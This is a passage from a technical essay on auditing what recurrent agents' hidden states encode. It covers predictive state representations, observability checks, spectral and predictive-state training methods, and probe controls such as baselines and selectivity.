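The theorem also requires the networks to agree on every possible input, which training never ensures. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks trained with identical settings performed similarly but had qualitatively different dynamics. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) searched for such differences by penalising each new network if a linear map could predict its activity from that of earlier ones. The new networks held information in patterns that changed throughout the trial, rather than at the stable or slowly changing points used by the usual solutions,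 and encoded the task's variables less linearly. Some did better under difficult conditions outside the training range, so harder tests can separate solutions that look equivalent in training. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that more complex tasks make networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike, while larger networks are more alike in both.

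For some world models, the training objective narrows the choice of coordinates. LeJEPA trains a network to predict its own representation of the next observation while keeping the representations spread out in a standard normal distribution. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives conditions under which this recovers the true state up to a linear map. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to models that take actions as input. In that setting, the learned coordinates can differ from the true ones only by a rotation or reflection. This preserves distances, so a planner that picks actions by distance to a goal works equally well in the learned coordinates.

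Their theorem assumes that every direction of the true state is more predictable than any nonlinear combination of directions. If 90% of the variance in the most predictable direction can be predicted, the figure for every other direction must exceed 81% (0.9 squared). In experiments the errors changed smoothly across this boundary, so the condition is sufficient but probably stricter than necessary. A larger limitation for auditing memory is that the theory assumes each observation determines the full state, so the agent has nothing to remember.

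### Directions that never reach an output

The step count in the small T-maze network has no effect on the output, yet a probe could read it perfectly. Control theory calls a system observable if its outputs over time, together with its inputs, determine its state. For a linear network with *n* hidden numbers, the check is to stack the matrices

$$C,\; CW,\; CW^2,\; \ldots,\; CW^{n-1}$$

and find the rank. If it is less than *n*, there is a direction along which anyone can shift the hidden state without changing any output, now or later. In the original network both rows of the stack are (1, 0), so the rank is 1 and the silent direction is (0, 1), the step count.

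In the new coordinates, the silent direction is (1, 1), which involves both units. An experimenter who notices that the second unit grows with every step might set it to zero to test whether the agent uses its step count. Three steps after a "Down" sign, this changes the vector from (1, 2) to (1, 0) and the output from −1 to 1, so the agent turns the wrong way. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the count matters. Shifting the vector along (1, 1) changes only the count and does not affect the turn.

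Checking only the current output can also miss information that affects later outputs. If each update added a tenth of the step count to the first number, the second row of the stack would be (1, 0.1) and the rank would be 2. The count would affect the next output but not the current one. Nonlinear networks have no general rank check of this kind. An auditor can shift the state and run the network through many continuations, but finding no effect in those doesn't rule out an effect in others.

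How much an auditor can learn about a hidden state depends on which outputs the auditor sees. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) applied this idea to language models whose system prompt the user can't read. In GPT-2, more than 30% of distinct hidden-state trajectories produced the same text, even over up to 100 successive outputs. For one type of model with memory, the figure was 80% for GPT-2 and 30% for LLaMA-2-7B. Whoever writes the system prompt can therefore choose among internal states that the user can't tell apart.

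Models fitted to data can also contain content that affects no prediction. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, generated data from a hidden Markov model with four states that follow one another in a noisy cycle. They then trained 400 "student" models, with 4 to 15 states, to predict part of the data from the rest, and all of them predicted well. The true state was easy to recover from any student's inferred state, but students varied widely in how well the true state could account for their inferred state. One student with eight states contained the correct cycle plus a side branch leading into it. The branch did not harm prediction because its states produced the same observations as states on the cycle.

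To detect extra dynamics, Dabholkar and Barak freeze each student and use only a few trials to fit a new readout for data the student has not seen. A student that uses two states where one would be enough must estimate the same quantity twice, each time from part of the data. In their simplest example, the expected loss from estimation error after *k* trials is about $1/k$ for such a student, against $1/(2k)$ for a student without the duplicate. Among students that predicted almost as well as the true model, those with low few-trial scores were the ones with extra dynamics. The difference shrinks as *k* grows, and the experimenter has to choose a suitable *k* for each dataset.

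Their other method doesn't require ground truth. They trained many models on recordings from monkeys solving a maze task and tried to reconstruct each model's state from every other's. If a model's state can be reconstructed from each of the others, it probably contains little that is peculiar to that model. Both methods help a scientist choose among models of a system. An auditor has no such choice, because the agent is already built and its state may really contain information it doesn't use. Comparing the agent with others trained on the same task would show what information their states share, but they might all keep a step count that none of them uses.

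### Hidden causes that no test can separate

The noise-free T-maze could be built in two ways. In one, the treasure sits in its arm from the start. In the other, both arms are empty until the agent enters the junction, when a mechanism puts the treasure in the arm that the sign indicated. Every test has the same prediction in both mazes after every history, so a single PSR describes both. For an agent in the corridor, a modeller would still write a different belief state in each maze, one about where the treasure is and the other about where it will appear.

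Inspecting the network's internals doesn't help. If two agents, one in each maze, start from the same weights and receive the same random numbers, training produces identical networks with identical hidden-state vectors. Any difference between "it represents where the treasure is" and "it represents where the treasure will be" must therefore come from the mazes.

An auditor can either claim only what the two descriptions have in common, that turning up after an "Up" sign will find the treasure, or add an observation. The descriptions are equivalent only for a given list of actions and observations, so one look through a window from the corridor into the upper arm would distinguish the mazes. But the look would not settle what the agent expects to see, because an agent trained without it had no reason to learn what the window would show.

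### The cost of running tests

The number of possible tests grows very quickly with their length. With 4 actions and 10 observations there are 40 possible steps, so there are $40^5$, or about 102 million, tests of length five. One run of five actions counts as a trial of all 100,000 tests with those actions, so there are only 1,024 different action sequences to run.

Each sequence needs many runs, however. In float/reset, the probability that a reset gives 1 is 0.5 after two floats and 0.375 after three. To tell a success probability $p_0$ from $p_1$, the usual approximation for the number of trials is

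$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% two-sided chance of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 0.5 and 0.375 this gives about 124 trials. For 0.375 and 0.3125, the next drop in the series, it gives about 459, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials. At 124 runs each, the 1,024 action sequences would take 126,976 runs, all from a single history. That is enough to detect a difference of this size in a probability near one half, but not to measure the tiny probabilities that most long tests have.

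Running a test also changes the state. In float/reset, the reset that reveals the answer puts the system back in the rightmost square, so the experimenter must float it twice more before the next trial. This is easy because floating always shows 0. In other systems, the same actions may not produce the same observations again. If a history contains five observations that each had a probability of 0.1, one attempt in 100,000 reproduces it on average, and 124 trials take about 12.4 million attempts.

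If a simulator can save and restore its exact state, the auditor doesn't have to recreate the same history for every trial. The auditor reads the agent's prediction once, then runs the test repeatedly from the saved state with fresh random numbers. Checking only the core tests also reduces the number of trials. Littman and Sutton's search finds five core tests for float/reset, and one of them always succeeds, so it needs no trials.

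Without a simulator, the auditor can pool different histories that gave similar readouts. When the readout was about 0.5, the test should have succeeded about half the time. Pooling does not require any history to repeat, but it is a weaker check. A readout that is always 0.5 would pass if the true probability were 0.25 after half of the histories and 0.75 after the rest. Sorting the occasions by another feature, such as the last observation, can expose the error if that feature separates the two groups.

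### Tests the agent never tries

A well-trained T-maze agent walks straight to the junction and never turns back to look at the sign, so recordings of its runs don't show what would happen if it did.

More data of the same sort would not fill the gap. Suppose a car's distance from the center of its lane is *z*, and the driving agent always steers by $a = -0.1z$. Leaving out noise, recordings show that each new distance is 0.9 times the old one. Three models fit perfectly:

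| Model of the next distance | On the agent's own steering | From *z* = 1 with *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *z* + *a* | 0.9*z* | 1.5 |
| 0.9*z* | 0.9*z* | 0.9 |
| 0.8*z* − *a* | 0.9*z* | 0.3 |

The middle model leaves steering out altogether, and the last has it backwards.

Some randomness in the agent's actions resolves this in principle. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a perfectly trained model must then get the effect of every action right. But if the random part of the actions has standard deviation σ, an imperfect model's squared error can be $1/\sigma^2$ times as large on more varied actions as on the agent's own behaviour, which is 100 times as large when σ = 0.1. The proof constructs one such model and doesn't show that every model is this bad.

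In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models trained without random actions predicted the agent's own behaviour accurately and other actions poorly. Planners that used these models chose action sequences that ended far from the predicted endpoint. Adding more random actions to the training data nearly eliminated the problem.

Recorded runs can also mislead an auditor because the agent chooses its actions in response to what it sees. Suppose pressing a button opens a door half the time, an open door always leads to the next room, and the agent walks forward only if the door opens. The door was then open in every run where the agent pressed and walked, so an auditor who counts successes among those runs will give the test "press, see it open, walk, see the next room" a probability of 1. The correct prediction is 0.5, because it assumes the agent presses and walks whatever it sees. The auditor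 can get this answer by estimating the probability of each observation given all the earlier actions and observations, then multiplying the results.

An auditor can test predictions about actions the agent never tries by taking over its controls. The auditor lets the agent reach some point in its normal way, reads the prediction from its hidden state, and then forces the unusual actions. Because the reading comes before the takeover, the network doesn't have to process an unusual history. If the readout's prediction is wrong, the agent may not be at fault, since its training may never have required a correct prediction for that test.

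### Rewards that no observation reveals

Tests check observations, which don't always include reward. In the T-maze described so far, the agent can walk back to the sign, so a test can distinguish the two layouts. If a door shut behind the agent and the two arms looked alike, every test would have the same prediction in both layouts, even though one turn would still earn 4 and the other −0.1. A PSR for this maze would therefore not record which layout the agent is in, the only fact it needs to choose the right turn.

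Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, prove that a linear PSR can reproduce a POMDP's rewards only if the rewards for each action, listed state by state, are a weighted sum of the core tests' outcome vectors. They checked 63 standard problems, and 8 did not meet this condition.

One of the eight problems is load/unload, in which an agent carries loads from one end of a five-cell corridor to the other. It sees whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying anything. The problem has ten states (five cells, loaded or not), but the linear dimension is only 5 because the load never affects an observation. The PSR therefore merges each loaded state with the unloaded state in the same cell. The closest linear approximation to the rewards gives 0.5 for being at either end, loaded or not, so the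 best plan under it is to go to one end and stay there. Baisero and Amato scored that plan by the true rewards, and it averaged 0.6, compared with 1.2 for random actions and 4.5 for the best policy. Of the six problems they could solve, the PSR's plan fell short of the best policy in five.

Their solution, the reward-predictive state representation, extends each test with a final action *z* and predicts

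$$r(qz \mid h) = P(q \mid h)\, R(hq, z)$$

which is the probability that the test *q* succeeds times the expected reward for then taking *z*. A dummy action that always earns 1 turns this back into an ordinary test prediction, so one set of numbers covers observations and rewards. The state never needs more entries than the POMDP has states. In all six problems the plans earned the same as those from the full POMDP. Earlier researchers had made the reward an observation, but that lets the agent work out hidden facts from its rewards, which changes the task.

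An auditor who checked only ordinary core tests in the load/unload task could find all five readouts perfect even if the agent had forgotten whether it was carrying a load. Adding readouts for expected reward would catch this, but they require a record of the rewards, which the auditor may have even if the agent doesn't.

### The dispute over knowledge as verifiable prediction

All of this matters more if predictions are the right thing to check, as Richard Sutton, who helped introduce PSRs, holds. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he argues that an AI system can maintain knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". The chess program Deep Blue checked its choice of move by searching ahead, but it relied on people to tune the function that scored positions. The backgammon program TD-Gammon improved its own scoring function. A database that contains "birds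 have wings" cannot check whether this is true, so people must catch its errors. Sutton thinks this limits such systems to a size that people can monitor.

Sutton has kept to this position. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he describes knowledge as statements about the stream of sensations, actions and rewards that an agent can test against that stream.

Sutton concedes, in a note dated a day before the essay, that "there is a book on the table" is easy to state but that even a small part of its verification, in terms of sights and touches, is very complex. In the slides for his talk *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, he acknowledges a great gap between facts such as who is president and predictions such as the color of a pixel in three steps. He also grants that experience is private and that other people can't verify it. That privacy is less of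 an obstacle with an artificial agent, because an auditor can record everything that reaches its sensors.

*When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) examines the idea that all knowledge is a collection of predictions, which requires a way to tell better predictions from worse ones. *What's a Good Prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) argues that accuracy, the obvious standard, can select the wrong prediction. It compares two estimates of a signal that switches on and off. One rises before the signal does. The other repeats the signal's last value, so it always reacts too late, yet it has the lower total error. If the signal indicates a collision, the late estimate can't help the agent avoid it.

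Kearney and colleagues found the same problem in a walled pen in the game Minecraft, where an agent learned to predict whether it would touch a wall if it reached out. One version of the prediction used pixels from the agent's view, while the other had a single constant input and could predict a touch only when the agent was already touching the wall. The constant version looked better by the standard estimate of learning error. The researchers then used each version to train further predictions about walls to the left and right. Those built on the constant version were badly wrong, and predicted a wall on the agent's left even as the agent turned away from one. The error estimates for these further predictions differed little between the good ones and the bad.

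Kearney and colleagues propose looking at how the agent learns, in particular which inputs have large weights that have stopped changing. This measure separated the two versions. They accept that predictions can be the building blocks of knowledge and admit that their on-off signal is contrived. They could tell which Minecraft predictions were bad only by comparing them with the true position of the walls, which they knew because the pen was so simple.

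The examples are stronger evidence against relying on average error than against verification. The error scores average over whatever the agent happened to experience, and it was usually not touching a wall, so a version that always predicts no touch can score well. A test from one chosen history would expose that version. The tester would place the agent in front of a wall it hasn't yet touched, read the prediction, and then make the agent reach out.

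This reply doesn't answer their broader point that an accurate prediction may be useless. For example, the step count in the two-number T-maze network would pass every test of whether it predicts when "Junction" appears, but it never affects the turn. Sutton's slides come close to this point by defining a good state as a summary of experience that is useful for both prediction and control.

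## Training recurrent networks to hold checkable predictions

Checking a PSR means comparing its state with how often tests succeed. Building one is harder, because the builder usually has only recorded runs and doesn't know the environment's dynamics. The strictest methods learn a PSR from these runs and find a correct one if there is enough data. Looser methods train an ordinary recurrent network toward predicting its own future observations. They are easier to apply but make less of the hidden state checkable.

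### Spectral learning

In *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations*, Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon learn a PSR with averages and matrix algebra. They cut each recorded run into a past, one middle step and a future, and estimate three kinds of probability, known as moments: how often each group of histories occurs, how often it occurs and a given test then succeeds, and how often both happen with a particular action and observation in between.

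Two coins are enough to show the method. Suppose someone picks one of them at random and flips it repeatedly. One lands heads 60% of the time, the other 40%. There are no actions, the history is the first flip, and the test is the second:

| | Then heads | Then tails |
|---|---|---|
| First flip heads | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| First flip tails | 0.24 | 0.26 |

A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits such a table into simple patterns and gives the strength of each. Here there are two patterns, with strengths 0.50 and 0.02, so the state has two numbers. The strong pattern makes all four outcomes equally likely. The weak one makes repeats slightly more common than changes, and it is the only sign that there are two coins. In a table estimated from data, noise gives every pattern some strength, so the modeller keeps only the strongest few. Dropping the weak pattern here would produce a model that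 always predicts 0.5.

The SVD also supplies a matrix *U*, whose columns are weighted combinations of tests. The state *b* holds the predicted values of those combinations, and multiplying it by *U* gives back the predictions of the individual tests. For each action *a* and observation *o*, the update matrix is

$$B_{ao} = U^\top P_{T,ao,H}\,(U^\top P_{T,H})^{+}$$

where $P_{T,H}$ is the table of histories and tests, $P_{T,ao,H}$ is the table with a step in between, and the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, the matrix counterpart of division. The new state is $B_{ao}b$, rescaled.

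The algorithm computes this formula once instead of repeatedly improving a guess, so it can't get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists. If the environment has a finite linear dimension, and the chosen histories and tests are rich enough to reveal it, the estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach a correct PSR, up to a linear change of coordinates, as the data grow.

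Consistency promises nothing about a limited amount of data. If *x* is the probability of heads, the correct value after seeing a head is (*x* − 0.24)/*x*, since either coin gives heads and then tails with probability 0.24. Now suppose 100 sequences of three flips match the table above exactly, but the sequences with heads in the middle are each off by one:

| | HHH | HHT | THH | THT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
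| Expected | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Observed | 13 | 13 | 11 | 13 |

The formula then puts 0.26 in place of 0.24. After each successive head, the predicted probability of another falls, from 0.5 to 0.48, 0.46, 0.43, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and after the seventh it is −0.02. The correct value is 0.59. With 100 sequences, chance would usually produce larger estimation errors than these. Such small errors have a large effect because the formula divides by the strength of the weak pattern, 0.02, which can magnify an error fiftyfold. Boots and colleagues replace negative values with a small positive probability, but this does not correct the underlying error.

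Their own experiment used a simulated robot that saw a square arena with colored walls through a 16-by-16-pixel image. Because images rarely repeat exactly, they replaced individual tests with 2,000 scores of similarity to recorded image sequences. They learned a state of five numbers, the smallest size that gave good plans, from 10,000 random runs of seven steps. The robot needed an average of 22.8 actions to reach a view of the blue wall when it planned with this model, compared with 291.5 for random actions and 12.8 for a planner that knew the robot's true position and assumed it moved without error. The model was evidently accurate enough for this task, although a good plan doesn't test every prediction in the state.

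### Predictive state recurrent neural networks

*Predictive State Recurrent Neural Networks* (Downey, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses a spectral-style method only to set a recurrent network's starting weights. The network's state holds the expected values of features of the next few observations. Each feature is the cosine of a random weighted sum of those observations, and the network works with a compressed set of these features. In principle, an auditor can compute the same features from the observations that actually followed and compare their averages with those of the state's predictions.

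To set the starting weights, they need a rule that turns expectations about one stretch of the future into expectations about a slightly longer one. The data contain observations, not expectations, and the two stretches overlap, so the same chance fluctuations appear in both and would look like a real relationship in a direct regression. The remedy is to regress twice, as *Recurrent Predictive State Policy Networks* (Hefny, Marinho and colleagues, 2018) also does. The first regression predicts both stretches from the history, which averages out the noise, and the second predicts the expectations for the longer stretch from those for the shorter one. When both regressions are linear, there are again no local optima.

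The network then updates its state with

$$q_{t+1} = \frac{W(o_t, q_t) + b}{\lVert W(o_t, q_t) + b \rVert}$$

where *W* multiplies observation values by state values and adds up the products with learned weights. An exact PSR divides by the probability of the observation, which for continuous data means inverting a matrix at every step. Downey and colleagues found it impractical to train through that inverse, so they divide by the vector's length. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.97 and 0.24, which keep their ratio but no longer add up to one. With discrete observations and a single layer, the starting weights are still approximately consistent. With continuous observations, Downey and colleagues know of no such guarantee.

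Gradient training then changes the weights to reduce the error in predicted observations. That objective does not require each state value to stay equal to the expected feature it initially matched, so the original readout may be wrong by the end of training. An auditor would have to check it again on new data. Downey and colleagues measured how well the network predicted observations, but not whether its state values still matched those expected features.

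On that measure, it had lower error than LSTMs, GRUs, basic recurrent networks and Kalman filters on all three of the tasks tested, which were a simulated swimming robot, human motion capture and pen strokes. On English text, a compressed version beat an LSTM and a GRU with about as many parameters. The starting weights were essential, because gradient training from random weights failed to produce a usable model.

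### Adding rewards

Hefny and colleagues add actions and rewards. Their state describes future observations given future actions, and a second network chooses the next action from that state alone. After starting the filter by regression on exploratory runs, they train everything together to minimise

$$-\alpha_1 \times \text{expected reward} + \alpha_2 \times \text{squared error of the next predicted observation}$$

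They use one-step predictions because the agent's later actions depend on what it sees. Longer predictions fitted to the agent's own runs would mix an action's effects with whatever led the agent to choose it, as in the earlier example of the button and the door.

The second term keeps the state useful for predicting the next observation, but not necessarily for predicting the longer stretches that originally defined it. The first term may also move the state away from those predictions if that earns more reward.

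They tested the design on four simulated control tasks in which the agent saw joint angles but not speeds. They compared it with a GRU and a network that saw only the last one, two or five observations. The best predictive version scored significantly higher than both on Hopper, a one-legged robot. It beat only the short-window network on Swimmer and only the GRU on Walker2d. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, it beat the short-window network and did not differ significantly from the GRU.

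On Hopper, Hefny and colleagues' agent did worse when they froze the filter after the regression, removed the prediction term or started from random weights. Freezing the filter preserves the state's original meaning, so keeping that meaning lowered the reward here. They also found that agents learned faster and more stably when given recent observations alongside the state. As they point out, a sufficient state would have made those observations redundant.

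### Predictive-state decoders

Predictive-state decoders leave the recurrent network as it is. Venkatraman, Rhinehart and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive-State Decoders*, take an ordinary LSTM or GRU and add an output *F* that must predict the next *k* observations from the hidden state. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_t \lVert F(h_t) - (x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+k}) \rVert^2$$

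where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the original task and λ sets the weight of the predictions. *F* is a weighted sum plus a constant, and *k* is usually between 2 and 10.

This gives up the regression start and any guarantee of finding the right state. Venkatraman and colleagues note that the spectral guarantee was fragile anyway, because it requires unlimited data and a model of the right type. The decoder's targets are also less informative than test probabilities. Minimising squared error trains *F* to predict the average of each future observation, and an average of 0 could mean a certain 0 or an even chance of −1 and 1.

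They added decoders to LSTM agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning method and recorded the average return during training:

| Task | Without decoder | With decoder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 91.3 | 97.0 | 6.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 330 | 372 | 13.0% |
| Hopper | 1,103 | 1,195 | 9.1% |
| Walker2d | 383 | 416 | 8.6% |
| Walker2d, 10 times the data per update | 1,396 | 1,611 | 15.4% |

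All five gains were statistically significant, though runs varied widely. Venkatraman and colleagues tried values of λ from 10 down to one millionth, and for every *k* some values did worse than training without a decoder, so part of the gain may come from choosing the best value. The higher returns suggest that the extra loss improves training, but they don't measure how accurate the decoder's predictions were.

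### Predictions about other predictions

A decoder's prediction can't be checked until *k* steps later. Sutton and Tanner's *TD Networks* avoids this wait by training predictions on one another, a form of temporal-difference (TD) learning. The first unit predicts whether a certain observation will appear at the next step. The second predicts the first unit's output at the next step, so its prediction is about the observation two steps ahead. A designer fixes these links, which are called the question network. A separate set of learned weights, the answer network, computes the predictions.

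Sutton and Tanner tested TD networks on a row of seven positions, where the agent moves left or right at random and a signal appears only at the two ends. After 50 steps of experience, a TD network got 17% of its predictions about short action sequences wrong, compared with 53% for a method that waited for each sequence to occur in full. After 200 steps, the figures were 0.14% and 12%. These agents could see their position. In another experiment, the agent saw only the end signal, and the network's previous predictions were its only memory beyond the last action and observation. The network's errors approached zero over 250,000 steps.

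TD networks found only partial solutions to some other problems that involve hidden state. Nothing guarantees that the designer's questions include a set of core tests, or that the predictions preserve the information they will need later. Training error can also mislead an auditor, as with the Minecraft predictions about walls, because a unit can perfectly match a target that is wrong.

Units can also predict a total of future values. A value function normally estimates the sum of future rewards, counting later ones less, and a general value function does the same for any signal. In *General Value Function Networks*, Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) build recurrent networks in which each component of the hidden state is such a prediction, and ask whether this constraint makes training easier. An auditor can check a component against the signal's discounted total, averaged over many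 runs. But different futures can have the same total. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a value of 0.81 for touching a wall could mean that the agent is certain to touch it once, in three steps, or that it has an 81% chance of touching it at the next step and no chance after that.

Despite these difficulties, one reason to want a predictive state is that it treats situations with the same future alike. Rafols, Ring and colleagues tested this in *Using Predictive Representations to Improve Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated office with 1,696 combinations of position and direction. They gave one agent the correct results of every test up to four actions long, which sorted the combinations into 308 classes. This agent learned the way to the stairs faster than one that knew its exact position and direction. The advantage disappeared when the tests were limited to three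 actions. The experiment assumed correct predictions, so it doesn't show that an agent could learn them.

### An uncertainty term without a calibration test

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (April 2026) names two parts of the network's state, the estimate and the uncertainty, but doesn't tie them to particular future observations. RWKV is a recurrent design that can process a whole sequence in parallel during training, unlike older recurrent designs. The experiment used a small RWKV-style network rather than a full RWKV model.

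In the test task, a hidden label is either −1 or 1, and each observation is the label plus noise. The agent can wait, for a reward of −0.05, or guess, for a reward of 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The noise level varies between episodes and is also hidden. Two observations of 0.5 make a label of 1 almost certain at the lowest noise level, 0.3, but only 80% likely at the highest, 1.2.

Over three training runs, the agent with an uncertainty term earned 0.919 on average, and the one with a plain recurrent summary earned 0.924. On episodes noisier than any in training, the agent with the uncertainty term earned more, 0.650 against 0.643. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

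The paper reports a calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. This error is calculated from the scores the agent gave the two possible guesses when it guessed, not from the uncertainty term. It was 0.025 at familiar noise levels and 0.160 at the higher ones, compared with 0.024 and 0.164 for the plain summary. The paper therefore leaves untested whether the uncertainty term is large when the estimate is poor.

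The paper also reports a version whose state was trained to match the correct belief, taken from the simulator. On the noisier episodes, which differed from its training conditions, this version earned less (0.634) and its calibration error rose to 0.170. Training on correct beliefs did not improve the agent's calibration on these episodes.

### What a prediction head grounds

A prediction head, like the decoder *F*, turns a hidden state into a prediction. A head trained afterwards on an unchanged network is a probe. If the head's loss also trains the network, the loss influences what the hidden state contains, but observations still test only the head's output.

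In the T-maze, for example, a head can perfectly predict what the agent sees as it walks forward, whether or not the hidden state encodes the sign. Training on reward may lead the network to encode the sign, but the head's accuracy is not evidence that it does.

More generally, a linear head can't ground the whole hidden state if it has fewer outputs than the state has dimensions. Suppose the state has 64 numbers and the head predicts the next two observations, each made up of three numbers. The head has six outputs, so the state can change in at least 58 independent directions without affecting them, though some of those changes may affect later predictions through the recurrent update. To ground the whole state, the head must always give different outputs for different states, as *U* does in the spectral method when it turns the state into test predictions.

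Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states*, show that 2*p* + 1 outputs can be enough to identify a predictive state with *p* dimensions. The outputs are the expected values of random cosine features of a long enough stretch of future observations, and they almost always distinguish every state from every other. The theorem assumes that the states form a bounded region of a regular shape and that the predictions vary smoothly across it. Similarly, a typical curve in three dimensions doesn't cross itself, although curves on a flat sheet often do.

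Because the features are fixed in advance, two training runs can use the same ones and produce states in the same coordinates, which avoids the arbitrary axes that make ordinary hidden states hard to compare. But the identified state is the recurrent network's output, not its hidden vector. A second network predicts the next observation from that output alone, while the hidden vector carries the memory forward and may also contain other information. In tests on a worm's movements, with 41 measurements at each step, three features predicted the next measurements better than larger numbers of features did. This result doesn't establish that three features capture the worm's full predictive state.

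Zhang and Xu (2026), in *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?*, treat two hidden states as equivalent if every future experiment has the same expected result from both. If the hidden vector has *d* dimensions and the predictions vary in only *k*, the vector can change along up to *d* − *k* independent directions without affecting any prediction. In one experiment, a network read handwritten digits one pixel at a time, and they shrank its hidden state along directions that its 14 heads did not use. The heads' outputs changed by about $10^{-15}$, which is rounding error.

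Zhang and Xu check whether a few heads are enough by comparing them with a larger set of tests chosen in advance. The heads pass if any two states that differ substantially on the larger set also differ on the heads by more than the heads' own errors could explain. Zhang and Xu ran 337,500 trials of a simulated pendulum from 75 starting states. A set of three tests of whether the pole would stay upright failed the check, and a set of nine passed. The resulting guarantee is loose. If a correction to the hidden state preserves the heads' outputs, no expected test result will change by 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

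The number of trials needed grows quickly as the guarantees tighten. For a four-dimensional predictive state, their schedule requires about 10 billion trials even at moderate precision. They also prove that, without further assumptions, an auditor can't use recorded runs to certify predictions in situations the agent never visited, because two environments could agree everywhere the agent went and differ everywhere else.

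## Reading beliefs out of trained networks with probes

Most recurrent agents have no prediction heads, so finding out what their hidden states contain requires fitting a readout, called a probe, after training. Fitting a probe doesn't change the network, but the probe's score depends on both the probe and the network, and much of the work is separating their effects. The clearest results come from environments small enough that an experimenter can compute the correct belief after every history and look for it in the network.

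### Fitting a probe

To probe a T-maze agent for the sign, an experimenter might run the agent 1,000 times with its weights fixed and record the hidden vector *h* at step 25 of each run. Each vector gets a label, 1 if the sign was "Up" and 0 if it was "Down". The usual probe for a yes-or-no label is logistic regression, which computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

as the probability of "Up". Fitting chooses the weights *w* and the constant *c* to make the true labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. If the target is a belief over several states, linear regression finds a matrix *W* and a vector *c* that bring $Wh + c$ as close as possible to the belief.

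The experimenter then scores the probe on runs that it was not fitted to, because a linear probe on 64 hidden values can separate almost any 65 vectors perfectly, however they are labelled. If the recordings cover many steps of each run, each run has to be used entirely for fitting or entirely for scoring. Neighbouring steps often have similar vectors and the same label, so a probe fitted to part of a run can score well on the rest simply because the vectors are similar.

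Accuracy is also misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each label, corrects for this. In *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), networks counted open brackets in computer code, where high counts are rare, and ordinary and balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.55.

### What a score has to beat

Alain and Bengio, who gave probes their name, compared them to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead compare them to craftspeople, because a probe's score depends on what the probe itself can learn as well as on the network's activations. An experimenter can use several controls to find out how much of the score comes from the network.

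A raw-input baseline fits the same kind of probe to the network's input. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, measures how much a classifier can predict from the text alone, without the language model's internal activity. In the T-maze, a probe that receives only the current observation is right half the time, because every corridor square looks the same, so a higher score from the hidden state must come from memory. A probe that receives the whole history is always right, because the history includes the sign, so even a perfect score from the hidden state needs no computation beyond remembering.

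Probing an untrained network of the same design shows how much of a probe's score comes from the design alone. Suppose an untrained network has a single hidden number. At each step it multiplies that number by 0.9 and adds the input, which is +1 for "Up", −1 for "Down" and 0 for everything else. Twenty-five steps after the sign, the number is 0.07 or −0.07, so a probe can read the sign perfectly even though the network has had no training. Only the difference between the trained and untrained scores can be attributed to training.

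Shuffling the labels among runs removes any real connection between labels and hidden states. The probe should then score no better than chance on new runs. If it does better, information is leaking between the fitting data and the test data.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced, measure how much a probe can memorise. The experimenter gives each distinct input, such as a word, a fixed random label. Because the label stays the same wherever the input appears, a probe can learn the task, but only by memorising the assignments. The measure of interest is

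$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, and another scores 95% and 70%. The second result is better evidence about the network, despite the lower accuracy on the real task, because the gap between its scores, called selectivity, is larger. When Hewitt and Liang probed for parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

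A probe on a recurrent agent's hidden state may rely on the step number, because many labels change in a regular way as a run goes on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and states from earlier positions succeed more often. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn it only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they were detecting more than position. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

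These controls test whether a probe's success is genuine, but a failure needs checking too. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that a null result means little unless the probe could have detected an effect of the expected size. By the earlier formula for the number of trials, distinguishing 60% accuracy from 50% takes about 194 held-out runs. Even with enough runs, a linear probe's failure shows only that the property is not linearly readable where the experimenter looked, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes.

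### Mutual information with the exact belief

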